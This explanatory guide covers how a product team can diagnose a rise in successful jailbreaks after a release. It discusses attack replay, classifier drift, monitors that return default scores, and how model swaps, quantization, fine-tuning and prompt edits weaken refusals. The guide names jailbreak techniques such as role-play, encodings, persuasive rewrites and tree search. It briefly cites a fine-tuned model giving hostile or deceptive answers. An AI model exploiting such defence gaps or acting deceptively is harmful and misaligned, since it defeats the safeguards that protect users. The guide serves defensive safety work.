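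Most of the stored attacks should be ones that originally failed, because a regression shows up when failures turn into successes. The team also has to rerun the attacks on the old configuration instead of relying on the logged outcomes. Some logged attacks succeeded by luck and will succeed less often on any second run, so comparing their logged successes with fresh results would make the current product look safer than it is.

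One try per attack isn't enough, because the same prompt can give different results each time. Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, sent 876 harmful requests to each of four small open models 20 times, varying the temperature and the random seed. For 18% to 28% of the requests, depending on the model, the verdict changed between tries. Those requests contained no exploit, but results for jailbreaks vary too. In *Jailbreak Transferability Emerges from Shared Representations* (2025), nearly one in five jailbreak prompts received both the lowest and the highest possible score across ten answers.

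A paired test suits replay because each attack serves as its own comparison. In the simplest version, the team counts the attacks that succeed only on the current configuration (a) and those that succeed only on the old one (b):

z = (a − b) ÷ √(a + b)

Suppose a team replays 500 distinct attacks, of which 55 succeed only on the current configuration and 15 only on the old one. The other 430 have the same outcome on both, so they drop out of the calculation. The z statistic is (55 − 15) ÷ √(55 + 15), or about 4.8, a difference that chance alone would very rarely produce. If the team tries each attack several times, it can instead compare each attack's success rate on the two configurations.

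A replay's overall result can hide a weaker defence against one technique. *Alteron* (2026) describes a tool that reruns a fixed test set on successive versions of a text classifier. In a pilot, the tool flagged 16 regressions in 81 comparisons. Some new versions were better overall but failed more often on inputs altered in ways that should not have changed the verdict. A replay therefore needs a separate result for each technique, with enough stored attacks in each group for that result to be meaningful.

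A flat result may only mean that the stored attacks are too old. *JailMeter* (2026) reran 11 published jailbreak methods on 12 Llama and GPT models and found that success generally fell as the models got newer. Attacks that fail everywhere can't reveal a modest loss of protection. Developers may also have trained on public attacks. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (2025), one safety classifier scored 91.0% on public prompts and only 33.8% on new ones. A set drawn from the product's own recent logs is a better choice.

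In the invented product, the stored attacks succeed more often on the current configuration in all four groups. More skilled attackers could not have caused this increase, so the product has lost protection. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) recommends rerunning a frozen test suite whenever the model version or prompt template changes, and checking for faults such as weakened refusals. Doing this with stored attacks might have caught the regression before release.

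### Which layer let each attack through

The log can show where the protection failed. If an attack has no output-classifier score, the classifier probably never ran, which suggests a routing fault. If the score is above the old threshold but below the current one, someone has raised the threshold. If the classifiers gave an attack similarly low scores on both configurations but only the old configuration refused it, the weakened defence must be the model or the system prompt. If the attack is a new bypass, all the layers run normally on both configurations and fail to stop it.

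A recorded score may be a software default rather than the monitor's assessment. Leong (2026), in *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers*, tested reasoning models as safety monitors. When the limit on output length was too low, a model used all of it on hidden reasoning and returned nothing, so the software recorded a default score. With a limit of 16 tokens (short pieces of text), three models gave no valid scores in 100 tries each. A team that saw only the default scores might think the monitor had examined the attacks and found them harmless.

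A classifier can also stop working when nobody has edited it. Some classifiers read embeddings from another model, and those embeddings change when that model changes. *I Can't Believe It's Not Robust* (2026) simulated such changes and found that accuracy collapsed at a drift of only 1% to 2%. At the largest drift tested, only 36% of high-confidence verdicts were correct. In the log, this failure would look the same as a new bypass, because the classifier would run normally and pass the attack with high confidence. Replaying the stored attacks on the old configuration distinguishes the two, because the same classifier will score the attacks differently there if the embeddings have drifted.

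### Running recent attacks on the old product

The team should also run the second week's successful attacks on the old configuration. If they work there too, the release did not create the weakness. Together with the replay, this gives four possible results:

| | Recent attacks work as well on the old configuration | Recent attacks work less well on the old configuration |
|---|---|---|
| Stored attacks succeed more often on the current configuration | Both a regression and a new bypass | Defence regression |
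| Stored attacks do no better on the current configuration | New bypass | Weakness specific to the new version |

A weakness found only in the new version fits neither definition neatly. Known prompts work no better than before, but the new version is vulnerable to an attack that would have failed on the old one. This can easily happen when a developer replaces the underlying model.

In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) trained 150 small models to refuse harmful requests and tested each on 3,212 jailbreak prompts. Models that shared a pretraining run, the long first stage in which a model learns from a large body of text, broke on nearly the same prompts, with a correlation of 0.984. For models from separate runs on the same data, the correlation was 0.811. The most effective of 91 attack templates was the same for both models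 in 67% of pairs that shared a run, but in 27% of pairs from separate runs.

If the new model version comes from a new pretraining run, an old exploit that never worked before may start working, and it will look new to the team. The largest models in the experiment had only a billion parameters, so the effect may differ in commercial models. It is still worth asking the developer whether the two versions share a pretraining run.

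If the attacks do poorly on the old configuration, that doesn't by itself prove a regression. The team chose these attacks because they had worked on the current product, and some attackers had probably adjusted them until they did. They would tend to do somewhat worse on any other version, even one with equally strong defences, so the team also needs the stored attacks.

### Testing a suspected exploit with other requests

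If "none of these" had contained 366 attacks, the team would also have needed to know whether they shared a reusable exploit. Piet and colleagues' active monitoring procedure can help with this. It starts with conversations in which the model gave a harmful answer. A language model separates the suspected exploit from its payload, and the procedure then combines the exploit with ten other requests that the test model normally refuses.

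Each of the ten requests is for a different type of harm. The procedure counts the prompt as a jailbreak if the answers cover at least five types. It counts types because a prompt can be so long or specific that the model ignores the new request and keeps answering the old one. All ten answers would then be harmful but cover only one type.

Active monitoring missed 4.1% of the jailbreaks that had produced harmful answers and wrongly flagged 1% of harmless prompts. The paper's introduction misprints 4.1% as the true positive rate, which was 95.9%. On two types of computer-generated attack that were absent from the dataset, active monitoring caught 51% and 79% of those that produced harmful answers, compared with 10% and 14% for a detector that retrained itself every week.

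Piet and colleagues ran the combined prompts on Mistral-7B, which sometimes answers harmful requests without any exploit. A product team should instead run them on its own old and current configurations, and also run the ten requests without the exploit as a control. It should also expect to miss what Anthropic calls narrow jailbreaks, which unlock only one specific behaviour.

### Protection that decays without a release

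A product can lose protection even if nobody changes it. Piet and colleagues trained a detector on 2023 data and left it fixed, and its miss rate rose from 0.2% to 5.5% in nine months. A version retrained every week on its own verdicts, with no new human labels, caught 99.7% of jailbreaks over the whole period at a false positive rate of 0.1%, compared with 95.8% for the fixed one.

The dataset only approximates real traffic. About 3,000 of its 3,900 jailbreaks are random draws from 76 exploits on JailbreakChat, a website where users voted on jailbreaks. Piet and colleagues drew ten a day, giving more weight to exploits that were popular or quickly gaining votes. The other 900 or so came from forums and prompt-sharing sites. The dataset leaves out multi-turn attacks, and Piet and colleagues assume that attackers don't try to evade the detector, so real protection could decay faster.

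Spread evenly over nine months, the increase in missed jailbreaks is about 0.14 percentage points a week. Drift that slow would appear as a gradual climb, so it couldn't have caused the invented product's sudden rise, and replay would show no difference between the two configurations. But the published curve averages results over 28 days, so it would blur any sudden jump from a single popular exploit.

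*Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (2026) describes a safety classifier that the security company Sangfor deployed on 30 March 2026. Monitoring from April to June found many threats that it missed, and the researchers selected six to study. Three were jailbreak techniques: role-play, rewriting requests in classical Chinese, and hiding them in mathematical notation. The other three were harm categories that the classifier didn't cover, such as help with gambling.

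A gap in a classifier's categories could easily be mistaken for a regression. If the classifier doesn't recognise a kind of request, attackers can get it through with any technique, so successes may rise in several groups at once after the subject becomes popular. Replayed attacks would still succeed at the same rate as before, and a count by harm category would show the extra successes concentrated in one subject.

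Changes in harmless traffic can also lead to a real regression in the defence. *Beyond AUROC* (2026) points out that a threshold tuned on one mix of harmless prompts may produce more false alarms on another. If the team responds to complaints by loosening the threshold, more attacks will get through.

Automatic alarms for drift are useful but limited. Leong tested one that compares a classifier's latest scores with an earlier sample. It detected 86.8% of simulated changes, but false alarms rose 5.4-fold on mixed traffic without recalibration. The alarm detects only changes in the scores, which can happen without any loss of accuracy.

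Qian, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Unseen Jailbreak Sources*, designed a detector specifically for new attack methods. It compares the model's internal representations of the last ten prompts with each known method. It raises an alarm only if the closest match fits poorly three times in a row, so a switch from one known method to another shouldn't normally set it off. It detected 45.8% of new methods, and an alternative that used the whole history detected 64.8%. Both assume that attacks come from one method at a time. On a live product, where many people attack at once, a team might have to run the detector separately for each account.

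In *Regime-Conditional Verification*, Sandoval and Topcu (2026) repaired most of the drift they studied without retraining the classifier. They added a small program that estimates when the classifier's verdict is probably wrong and corrects it. The program also detected all ten simulated attack campaigns, but each involved a new harm category, so the result is little evidence of how well it detects new exploits.

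### When the pattern misleads

A regression can affect mainly one technique. *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (Franco, 2026) used the same 7,826 harmful requests to attack successive Anthropic models. Rewriting each request once to make it more persuasive worked for 0.42% of requests against Fable 5 and 7.63% against Fable 5.1. The success rate of tree search, which tries many rewrites and builds on the best ones, rose less, from 5.02% to 8.75%, and fell by nearly half on child-safety requests.

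In a live log, an 18-fold rise in persuasion would look much like a new bypass. Replaying known persuasive prompts on both versions of the model would show whether it had become weaker against them. In Franco's comparison, software wrote new prompts for each model, and the model that wrote them also changed between the two rounds, so it was not a strict replay. He therefore trusts the direction of the change more than its size.

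A new exploit may also become popular on the day of a release, since launches attract people who want to be first to break the product. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* reports that a hacker claimed to have broken Fable 5 shortly after its launch, though Anthropic said it was not a real jailbreak. The timing would then suggest that the release weakened the defence, even if the exploit would have worked the day before. The team can check this by running the exploit on the old configuration. If the release reached users in stages, the team can also compare accounts that were on different versions on the same day.

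A new bypass and a weakened defence can occur together. Suppose the 607 successes had instead divided into 150, 95, 60 and 56 for the four listed techniques and 246 for "none of these". The listed groups would be about 1.5 times as large as traffic predicts, with 121 extra successes. The same increase would raise "none of these" from 12.5 to about 19, leaving 227 successes from a new exploit.

The regression may have helped the new exploit too. If the exploit succeeds in 20% of tries against the old configuration and 30% against the current one, about 151 of its 227 successes would have happened without the regression, and the other 76 depended on it. Repairing the regression would then prevent about 200 successes in total, and blocking the exploit would prevent 227. Both figures include those 76.

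Attackers can also adapt to a weakness within hours. They switch to whichever technique now works, so a broad regression can soon look like a surge in one group. In Franco's tests, more than half of the successful tree searches against each Fable model succeeded at the first of up to three steps, with no human help. Successes from the first few hours after a release are therefore especially informative, as are those from accounts that kept sending the same prompts. Adaptation can't affect the replay, because the team collected the stored attacks before the weakness existed.

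## Which recent change let the attacks through?

The replay compared the invented product's old configuration as a whole with its current one, so it showed that the product had lost protection but not which change was responsible. Before the rise, the company had shipped a new model version, an edited system prompt and a new API route. These are only the changes people remember, and others may have reached users without an announcement, possibly including some made by another company.

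### Listing the changes

The team needs a list of every change to anything that affects the model's answers or the checks on them, including changes nobody expected to matter for safety. The list should go back a few weeks before the rise, because attackers may take time to find a weakness. For each change, the team notes when it took effect, which traffic it reached and how to undo it.

| What may have changed | What to look for in the request log |
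|---|---|
| Model version | The exact version that answered, which may differ from the one the product asked for |
| Weight precision | The build on each server. Storing a model's weights with fewer digits, called quantization, saves money but slightly changes its answers |
| Routing and fallback | The route, the group of servers, and whether a backup model answered |
| System prompt | The full text the model received, including anything other software added |
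| Sampling settings | The temperature and any limits on which words the model could choose |
| Context length | How much of the conversation and system prompt remained after any trimming |
| Tools | Which tools the model could use and what they returned |
| Safety classifiers | Each classifier's version, threshold and score, including missing scores |
| Feature flags | The state of each switch that turns code on for some accounts only |
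| Outside provider | The version the provider reports, and the answers to test prompts the team sends regularly |

### Comparing the settings with the log

Configuration files show the setup engineers intended, which may differ from what ran. In July 2025, xAI's chatbot Grok began posting offensive messages on X. According to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'*, an update to other code had brought back a set of old instructions, and the update stayed live for 16 hours. Anyone checking only the current prompt file could have missed those instructions. Anthropic's bioweapon classifiers were missing for much longer, and The Next Web reports that they failed to screen about 133 million exchanges from roughly 50,000 people.

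The team can combine the logged details of each request into one record, count how often each combination occurs, and compare the counts with the settings. In the invented product, the settings page shows the output classifier as on everywhere, but requests through the new API route have no output-classifier score.

A missing score could be a logging fault, so an engineer sends a harmless test phrase that the classifier always blocks. The phrase gets through on the new route and is blocked on the old one, which confirms that the classifier isn't running on the new route. Making this classifier stricter as a temporary measure would have had no effect on that route.

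### Silent changes by a model provider

When a product uses another company's model, that model can change without the product team doing anything. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) monitored 189 endpoints (addresses through which customers use a particular model) from ten providers for more than four months. Every hour, they sent each endpoint the letter "x" and recorded the model's probabilities for the most likely first words of its reply. These probabilities vary slightly between identical requests, so the researchers compared averages over 24 requests with averages over the next 24.

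They found 37 suspected changes on 29 endpoints. They name four providers that were asked about earlier suspected changes. Two did not reply, and two declined to give details.

Most endpoints don't return probabilities, but *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that needs only the text. It looks for short prompts where two words are almost equally likely to begin the reply, because even a tiny change to the model can then favour one of them. Over 23 days, the method found lasting changes in 8 of 53 endpoints. For one of them, the provider's public changelog showed that it had redirected requests for a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model to an entirely different 14-billion-parameter model. A team still requesting the old model by name would have been running one it had never tested.

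These results imply that a given endpoint has roughly a 2% to 5% chance of a detectable change in any week. A silent change is therefore unlikely to explain a rise in one particular week, but hourly monitoring by the first method would cost only about $0.14 a year per endpoint at GPT-4.1 prices. Both methods need samples from before the change, so the team has to start monitoring before anything goes wrong.

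A positive result doesn't show what changed or whether the model now refuses less. *API-TAIL* (2026) points out that honest providers also alter a model's output through undocumented sampling settings and default system prompts. *AgentProv* (2026) reports that a provider's own system prompt can cause text-based tests to falsely indicate that the provider has substituted another model. A team that detects a change should replay its stored attacks before blaming the provider.

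### Matching changes to the start of the rise

Next, the team charts the success rate by hour and marks when each change took effect. A change that came after the rise began can't have started it. Charting each product surface, region and account type separately helps, because changes often reach them at different times. If a new model version reached Europe on Tuesday and North America on Thursday, but the rate rose in both on Tuesday, something else probably caused the rise.

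In the invented product, the new model version and system prompt reached both the app and the API, but all 708 confirmed successes came through the API. The new API route is therefore the most likely cause. The evidence is not conclusive, because the API had more successful attacks than the app even before the route opened, and the two may attract different attackers.

A staged rollout, in which a company releases a change to some accounts before others, provides a better comparison. Accounts with and without the change are exposed to the same news and shared jailbreak prompts on the same days. The comparison is most reliable if the company chose the early accounts at random, because customers who ask for early access may differ from the rest, and some may be attackers.

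Small rollouts provide little data, though. Suppose a change reached a random tenth of the invented product's API accounts three days before the others. Those accounts would make about 430 jailbreak attempts in that time. If the change doubled the real success rate from 2.5% to 5%, the team would see about 21 successes instead of 11. The z-score would be about 2.3 if the attempts were independent, but only about 1.0 with the design effect of 4.9 used earlier.

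A rise that comes right after a change doesn't prove that the change caused it, because the change may only have made an older fault worse.

### Three overlapping faults at Anthropic

Anthropic ran into several of these problems in August and September 2025, though the case concerned the quality of Claude's answers, not jailbreaks. *A postmortem of three recent issues*, which the company published that September, traces the trouble to three infrastructure faults that overlapped in time.

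The first fault began on 5 August, when about 0.8% of requests to the Sonnet 4 model went to servers set up for much longer conversations. On 29 August, a routine change to how the system spread requests across servers sent many more to the wrong ones, and in the worst hour, on 31 August, the fault affected 16% of Sonnet 4 requests. Routing was also "sticky", meaning that once a user's request had gone to the wrong server, their later requests were likely to go there too. Some people therefore had repeated problems while others noticed nothing.

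A second fault began on 25 August. A wrong setting on one type of chip occasionally made the model produce very unlikely text, such as Thai or Chinese characters in an answer to an English question.

The third came from an attempt to fix an older problem. In December 2024, engineers found that the code sometimes dropped the most probable next word, and they added a workaround. In late August they rewrote the code and removed the workaround, believing they had fixed the cause. But the workaround had also been hiding a deeper fault in a fast, approximate method of finding the most probable words. That fault appeared or disappeared depending on unrelated details, such as whether debugging tools were on.

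Each fault produced different symptoms, on different platforms and at different rates, so the reports looked like random deterioration. Anthropic's evaluations didn't detect the drop in quality users described, and its privacy rules limited engineers' access to the conversations. When complaints jumped on 29 August, the company didn't immediately connect them with that day's routing change. Making that connection would have led engineers to the change that spread the first fault, not to the one that introduced it more than three weeks earlier.

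Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* attributes a month of complaints about the company's coding tool in spring 2026 to a lower default level of reasoning effort, a caching bug and a new line in the system prompt. The three changes affected different traffic on different schedules. Two unrelated experiments made the caching bug hard to reproduce, and one of them suppressed it in most command-line sessions, so engineers missed it even when they tested the public version.

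### Replaying attacks on all eight combinations

The team suspects only three changes, so it can test every combination. It sets up eight private copies of the invented product, one for each combination of the old or new model, the old or new system prompt, and the output classifier running or missing. It then sends the same 1,000 stored attacks once to each copy and counts the successes.

| | Output classifier running | Output classifier missing |
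|---|---|---|
| Old model, old prompt | 28 | 55 |
| New model, old prompt | 30 | 65 |
| Old model, new prompt | 29 | 56 |
| New model, new prompt | 32 | 67 |

Removing the output classifier accounts for about four-fifths of the increase in successful attacks. All three changes together raise the number of successes by 39, from 28 to 67. Removing the classifier adds 27 or 35, depending on the model, for an average of 31. The new model adds 6.5 on average and the new prompt adds 1.5.

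Testing fewer combinations could give a confusing answer. Adding each change separately to the old product would give increases of 2, 1 and 27, which total 30. Undoing each change separately in the current product would give reductions of 11, 2 and 35, which total 48. Neither total matches the actual increase of 39, because the model and the classifier appear to affect each other.

Before relying on these differences, the team has to check which ones are larger than chance would produce. The effect of the classifier alone clearly is. At most 83 attacks gave different results on the two copies, so the paired test used earlier gives a z of at least 27 ÷ √83, or about 3.0. If every attack that worked with the classifier also worked without it, z would be about 5.2.

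Changing only the model adds two successes, so the z-score for that change can't exceed 1.4. The z-score for the prompt change can't exceed 1. This test can't distinguish either effect from zero, but it can't rule out a small effect either.

The apparent interaction is harder to judge. The new model adds 2 or 3 successes when the classifier runs and 10 or 11 when it is missing, a difference of 8. If the results of the eight runs are independent, the standard error of that difference is about 9, so chance could easily produce it. An interaction is still plausible, because a working classifier could block the extra harmful answers that the new model gives.

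Using the same attacks in every run reduces the error only if each attack tends to give the same result each time, and many don't. In Larsen's tests, 5% to 12% of harmful requests received different verdicts across five runs even at temperature 0, although the judge's inconsistency caused some of this. Five percent of 1,000 attacks is 50, far more than the 8 in question.

The team therefore repeats the whole replay. Ten runs of each combination take 80,000 conversations. If most of the error comes from random outputs, this would reduce it from about 9 to about 3, and a difference that stayed at 8 would have a z of about 2.7. Repeated runs give more precise results for these 1,000 attacks, but the team would need more attacks to know whether the interaction also holds for others.

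Changes to a deployed product can interact. OpenAI withdrew an April 2025 update that had made ChatGPT too eager to please. Its early assessment was that several changes, each of which had looked beneficial on its own, may have caused the problem when combined.

The three changes on the list are enough to explain the rise without another important change. Successes rose 2.4-fold in the replay, from 28 to 67, and the rate of confirmed successes on the live API rose by the same factor, from 2.5% of attempts to 6.1%. This match is meaningful only if nearly all of the second week's API attempts used the new route. Nearly all of them lack an output-classifier score in the log, because existing customers had also moved to that route. If 4,000 of the 10,000 attempts had used the old route, the replay would predict about 480 successes, leaving about 130 of the 607 unexplained.

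### Bisecting a longer list

Ten changes would have 1,024 combinations, and replaying 1,000 attacks on each would take more than a million conversations. Programmers usually search a long list of changes by bisection. They put the changes in chronological order and test the version halfway between the last good one and the first bad one. If that version is bad, the responsible change is in the earlier half; otherwise it is in the later half. They keep halving what remains until one change is left, which takes six tests for 64 changes.

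Some changes are more likely than others to be the cause, even before any testing. *BISCEPTER* (2026) found that the most recent 0.69% of code changes had introduced half the bugs in the large software systems it studied. Its search method uses this pattern and needed about 26% fewer steps on average than ordinary bisection.

Random outputs make bisection unreliable, because misjudging one version sends the search into the wrong half of the changes. Suppose each step replays 100 attacks, and the true success rate is 2.8% before the responsible change and 6.7% after it. If the team calls a version bad when five or more attacks succeed, it will misclassify a good version about 15% of the time and a bad one about 19% of the time. It would complete six steps without an error only about a third of the time. With 1,000 attacks per step and a cutoff of 45 successes, errors would be rare.

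The original rise may also be a false alarm, so the team should retest both ends of the range before searching between them. In *Flake Aware Culprit Finding*, Henderson, Dorward and colleagues (2023) studied 13,600 software tests at Google that had started to fail. About 40% had failed at random, not because of a code change. Their search method estimates the probability that each change is the cause, and that none is, then updates these estimates after each result. When a real culprit existed, the method found it 97.5% of the time, compared with 96.1% for simple bisection, and it had a larger advantage in recognising false alarms.

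That method assumes that a broken version never passes by luck, which doesn't hold for jailbreaks, since most attacks fail even on a weakened product. *Git Bayesect* (hauntsaninja, 2026) describes a tool that allows for a broken version passing by luck and a sound one failing by luck. In its worked example, any of four changes could be responsible, and a behaviour appears in 20% of tests before the responsible change and 80% after it. The behaviour then appears in one test of the version made by the second-oldest change. This raises the probability that each of the two older changes is responsible from 25% to 40%, and lowers it to 10% for each of the two newer ones. The tool can also work when nobody knows the two rates in advance.

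However, the tool assumes that a single change caused the shift. In the invented product, if the company had removed the classifier first, then changed the model and then the prompt, successes would have risen from 28 to 55, 65 and 67. If it had changed the model and the prompt before removing the classifier, they would have risen from 28 to 30, 32 and 67. Bisection would identify the classifier's removal in both cases, but the increase at that step would be 27 in the first and 35 in the second. It would then stop without testing whether the new model had made the problem worse.

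Delta debugging, described in *Yesterday, My Program Worked. Today, It Does Not. Why?* (Zeller, 1999), can find several changes that cause a failure only in combination. It tests subsets of the changes to find the smallest set that makes a program fail. In one case it traced a fault to a single change among 178,000 altered lines within a few hours. That program either worked or didn't, but jailbreak success is a rate, so a team would have to replay many attacks for each subset. Some subsets may also be impossible to run, for example if the new system prompt relies on a tool that only the new model can use.

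Once the team knows which change let the attacks through, it can look for the part responsible by ablation, which means removing parts and retesting. xAI used ablation to find the instructions behind Grok's posts. In a statement quoted by Willison (2025), the company blamed three lines, including one telling Grok to reply "just like a human". In 2026, Anthropic used ablation on a system prompt line that limited the length of Claude's answers. The line had passed several weeks of internal testing, but a broader set of evaluations showed a 3% drop on one of them.

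### Reverting the change and restoring it

Engineers usually test a suspected cause by undoing the change and seeing whether the success rate falls, but it could fall for other reasons. Attackers may have lost interest, the company may have suspended their accounts, or a school holiday may have ended. Engineers may also have changed something else on the same day.

Undoing the change, restoring it and undoing it again gives stronger evidence than undoing it once, because another cause would have to appear and disappear on the same schedule. In the invented product, the team tests a private copy of the current configuration, where 67 of the 1,000 attacks succeed. The count should fall to about 32 when the team switches the output classifier on, and return to about 67 when the team switches it off again. If the count stays low, something else changed during the test.

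Henderson and colleagues check their culprits in much the same way. They rerun the test on the suspected version and the one just before it, at least eight times each. They look for failures both before and after passes, so that a temporary disturbance in the test environment can't explain the difference. They repeat the check 17 hours later in case the result depends on the time of day.

The team shouldn't restore the fault on the live product, because that would let attackers back in. It can instead switch the classifier on for a random half of API accounts a day before the others and compare the two halves that day. At the second week's rate, the delay would allow about 23 extra successful jailbreaks, so the team may decide that the private test is enough.

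A single rollback may be all a company can do, especially if it can't reproduce the fault. In 2025, Anthropic undid its change to word selection on Sonnet 4 as a precaution, although it had investigated extensively and couldn't reproduce the bug on that model. That September it also fixed the routing fault and the wrong chip setting, which had both affected Sonnet 4, so better answers afterwards couldn't have shown whether the word-selection bug had ever affected the model.

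## How do model swaps, prompt edits and missing classifiers raise the rate?

In the invented product, the missing output classifier caused most of the rise in jailbreak success. The main cause could easily be different in another product, because each layer stops different attacks. Published tests give some idea of how much protection a change to each layer can remove, and which attack techniques are likely to succeed more often as a result.

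### A new model version

Developers train language models on examples of requests to refuse, and the models have to generalize to requests that aren't in those examples. A new version usually learns from different examples, and its developer may also have trained it to refuse fewer harmless requests. It can therefore become harder to jailbreak with one technique and easier with another.

A more capable model can also have weaknesses that its predecessor lacked. *Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) explains that models pick up skills in pretraining, such as reading unusual encodings, that safety training may not cover. Some encoded attacks that worked on GPT-4 failed on GPT-3.5 Turbo because the weaker model couldn't understand them. An upgrade could therefore raise the success rate of encoded attacks even if plain harmful requests fail more often.

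In *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (2023), an early study of version changes, Chen, Zaharia and Zou sent 100 sensitive questions to the March and June 2023 versions of two OpenAI models. They asked the questions both plainly and inside a well-known role-play jailbreak. The table shows the share of questions each version answered.

| | March 2023 | June 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, plain question | 21% | 5% |
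| GPT-4, with the jailbreak | 78% | 31% |
| GPT-3.5, plain question | 2% | 8% |
| GPT-3.5, with the jailbreak | 100% | 96% |

GPT-4 became much harder to jailbreak in three months. GPT-3.5 seems to have become slightly worse on plain questions and slightly better against the jailbreak, but with only 100 questions, chance could produce differences that small. The test also used only one jailbreak, which was already famous, and OpenAI may have trained GPT-4 against it. The improvement is therefore weak evidence about other techniques.

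In March, GPT-3.5 refused 98% of the harmful questions when they were asked plainly but answered all of them when they were put inside the jailbreak. A team that tested this version only with plain requests before release would have thought it was safe.

More recent version changes have also raised jailbreak success in some cases and lowered it in others. GPT-6 Astra refused far more requests than its predecessor in OpenAI's cybersecurity jailbreak tests, while the success rate of Franco's persuasive rewrites rose by about 7 percentage points from Fable 5 to Fable 5.1. If such rewrites made up a fifth of a product's recorded attempts, that rise would add about 1.4 percentage points to the overall success rate, compared with the total rise of 2 points on the invented product's dashboard. Most attackers are less systematic than Franco's software, so the effect on live traffic would probably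 be smaller.

### Compressed, fine-tuned and fallback models

A product can start using a different model while the name in its settings stays the same. This can happen through quantization, which compresses a model by rounding its weights. Going from 16-bit to 4-bit weights reduces the number of values each weight can take from about 65,000 to 16.

Rounding mostly changes the model's close decisions. Suppose a model has a 52% chance of starting its reply to a certain jailbreak with a refusal and a 48% chance of starting to comply, and rounding reverses those figures. At temperature 0, the model always picks the more likely option, so a jailbreak that always failed will now always work. At temperature 1, its success rate will rise only from 48% to 52%. At either temperature, rounding will hardly affect a plain request that the model has a 99.9% chance of refusing.

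*Decoding Compressed Trust* (Hong, Duan et al., 2024) found that quantizing models to 4 bits, which means rounding their weights to save memory, largely preserved their trustworthiness, while quantizing to 3 bits reduced it considerably. Removing (pruning) half of a model's weights also did clear damage. *Q-resafe* (2025) reports that the loss of safety from quantization depends on the method and on the calibration data, the sample text used to decide how to round. A change log that says only "4-bit" therefore leaves out two details that affect safety, the method and the calibration data.

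A compressed model can raise the live jailbreak rate even if its average success rate on stored attacks is the same as the original model's. Suppose 20 of 1,000 stored attacks stop working on the compressed copy and 20 others start. The replay will show no overall change, but attackers will drop the 20 that stopped working and share the 20 that started. The team can catch this by listing which attacks changed as well as comparing the totals.

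Fine-tuning, which trains an existing model further on a smaller set of examples, can weaken refusals much more. Operators use it to teach a model a company's tone or specialist vocabulary. In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety, Even When Users Do Not Intend To!*, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned two models on Alpaca, a public set of ordinary instructions and answers. The share of harmful requests that produced harmful answers rose from 5.5% to about 32% for GPT-3.5 Turbo, and from 0.3% to about 16% for Llama 2 7B Chat.

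*Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (2025) offers an explanation. Safety training mainly changes the first few words of a model's answer, and the model tends to continue as it began, whether by refusing or complying. Fine-tuning on examples that always begin with a helpful answer can easily overwrite those first few words.

Those figures are for plain requests, but fine-tuning can also make jailbreaks succeed more often. In 2024 the security company Robust Intelligence tested versions of Llama 2 7B that other researchers had fine-tuned for biomedicine, finance and law, and found that they complied with jailbreak instructions more than three times as often as the original. All of these models are old and mostly small, and some providers now screen fine-tuning data or put classifiers around the fine-tuned model. A team should still replay its stored attacks on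 every fine-tuned copy, even if none of the training examples concerned safety.

Some harm from fine-tuning won't appear in the jailbreak success rate. *Emergent Misalignment* (Betley et al., 2025) found that GPT-4o, after fine-tuning on insecure code, gave hostile or deceptive answers to about a fifth of a selected set of harmless questions. This model still refused harmful requests far more often than a copy trained to comply with them.

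A fallback model answers when the main one is overloaded or unavailable. It is often older, with less training against recent jailbreaks. In the invented product, the real success rate on the API was 2.5% in the baseline week. If an older model that attackers beat 40% of the time had answered 5% of those attempts, the rate would have been:

95% × 2.5% + 5% × 40% = 4.4%

A log that records only the requested model would not show the reason. But the extra successes would cluster in busy hours, and the rate would fall again when the load fell. Help from an older model may also be less dangerous, so the team should judge severity by the model that answered.

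### Edits to the system prompt

The simplest way a prompt edit can weaken a product is by removing a line that was preventing harmful answers. In *Defending ChatGPT against jailbreak attack via self-reminders* (2023), Xie and colleagues wrapped each user's message in text reminding ChatGPT to answer responsibly, and the success rate of their jailbreaks fell from 67% to 19%. An editor who deleted an equally effective reminder to save space could more than triple the rate. Developers have since trained models more heavily against jailbreaks, so a reminder probably makes less difference today.

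The effect of removing a system prompt varies between models. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi and colleagues (2024) altered the weights of open models to suppress refusals. The altered Llama 2 7B complied with about 23% of harmful requests with its standard system prompt, which contains detailed safety guidelines, and about 80% without it. The altered Qwen 7B, whose standard prompt is much shorter and has no such guidelines, complied with 79% with the prompt and 75% without it.

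The Llama result suggests that a safety prompt can hide damage to a model's own refusals. A company might install a model with weaker refusals in March and see no effect, then shorten the prompt in April and see a sudden rise in jailbreak success. The April edit would look like the whole cause, even though a soundly trained model would have been much safer with the same shortened prompt. This is one reason to replay attacks on combinations of changes.

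*On Prompt-Driven Safeguarding for Large Language Models* (Zheng et al., 2024) found that, internally, safety prompts pushed harmful and harmless requests alike towards refusal, without making the models much better at telling them apart. Removing a safety line should therefore also reduce wrongful refusals, which can make the product look better on that measure. If complaints about refusals fall in the same week that jailbreaks increase, a loosened prompt is a plausible cause, though a new model or a more lenient classifier would produce the same pattern.

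Adding a line to a prompt can raise the jailbreak rate as much as deleting one. Suppose an operator tells a model to stay in character at all times for a storytelling feature, but keeps an earlier line telling it to decline requests for malware. A role-play attack brings the two instructions into conflict, and the model may follow either. Successes would then rise mostly among role-play attacks, as they would if attackers had found a new role-play exploit. Replaying old role-play attacks with and without the added line would distinguish the two causes.

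The operator's instructions can also conflict with the user's. In *The Instruction Hierarchy* (2024), Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI argue that models are vulnerable partly because they often give both the same priority. They trained GPT-3.5 Turbo to prefer the operator's instructions, and it became more resistant even to kinds of attack absent from the training. Moving safety rules out of the system prompt and into an ordinary message could remove this protection, even if the wording of the rules stays the same.

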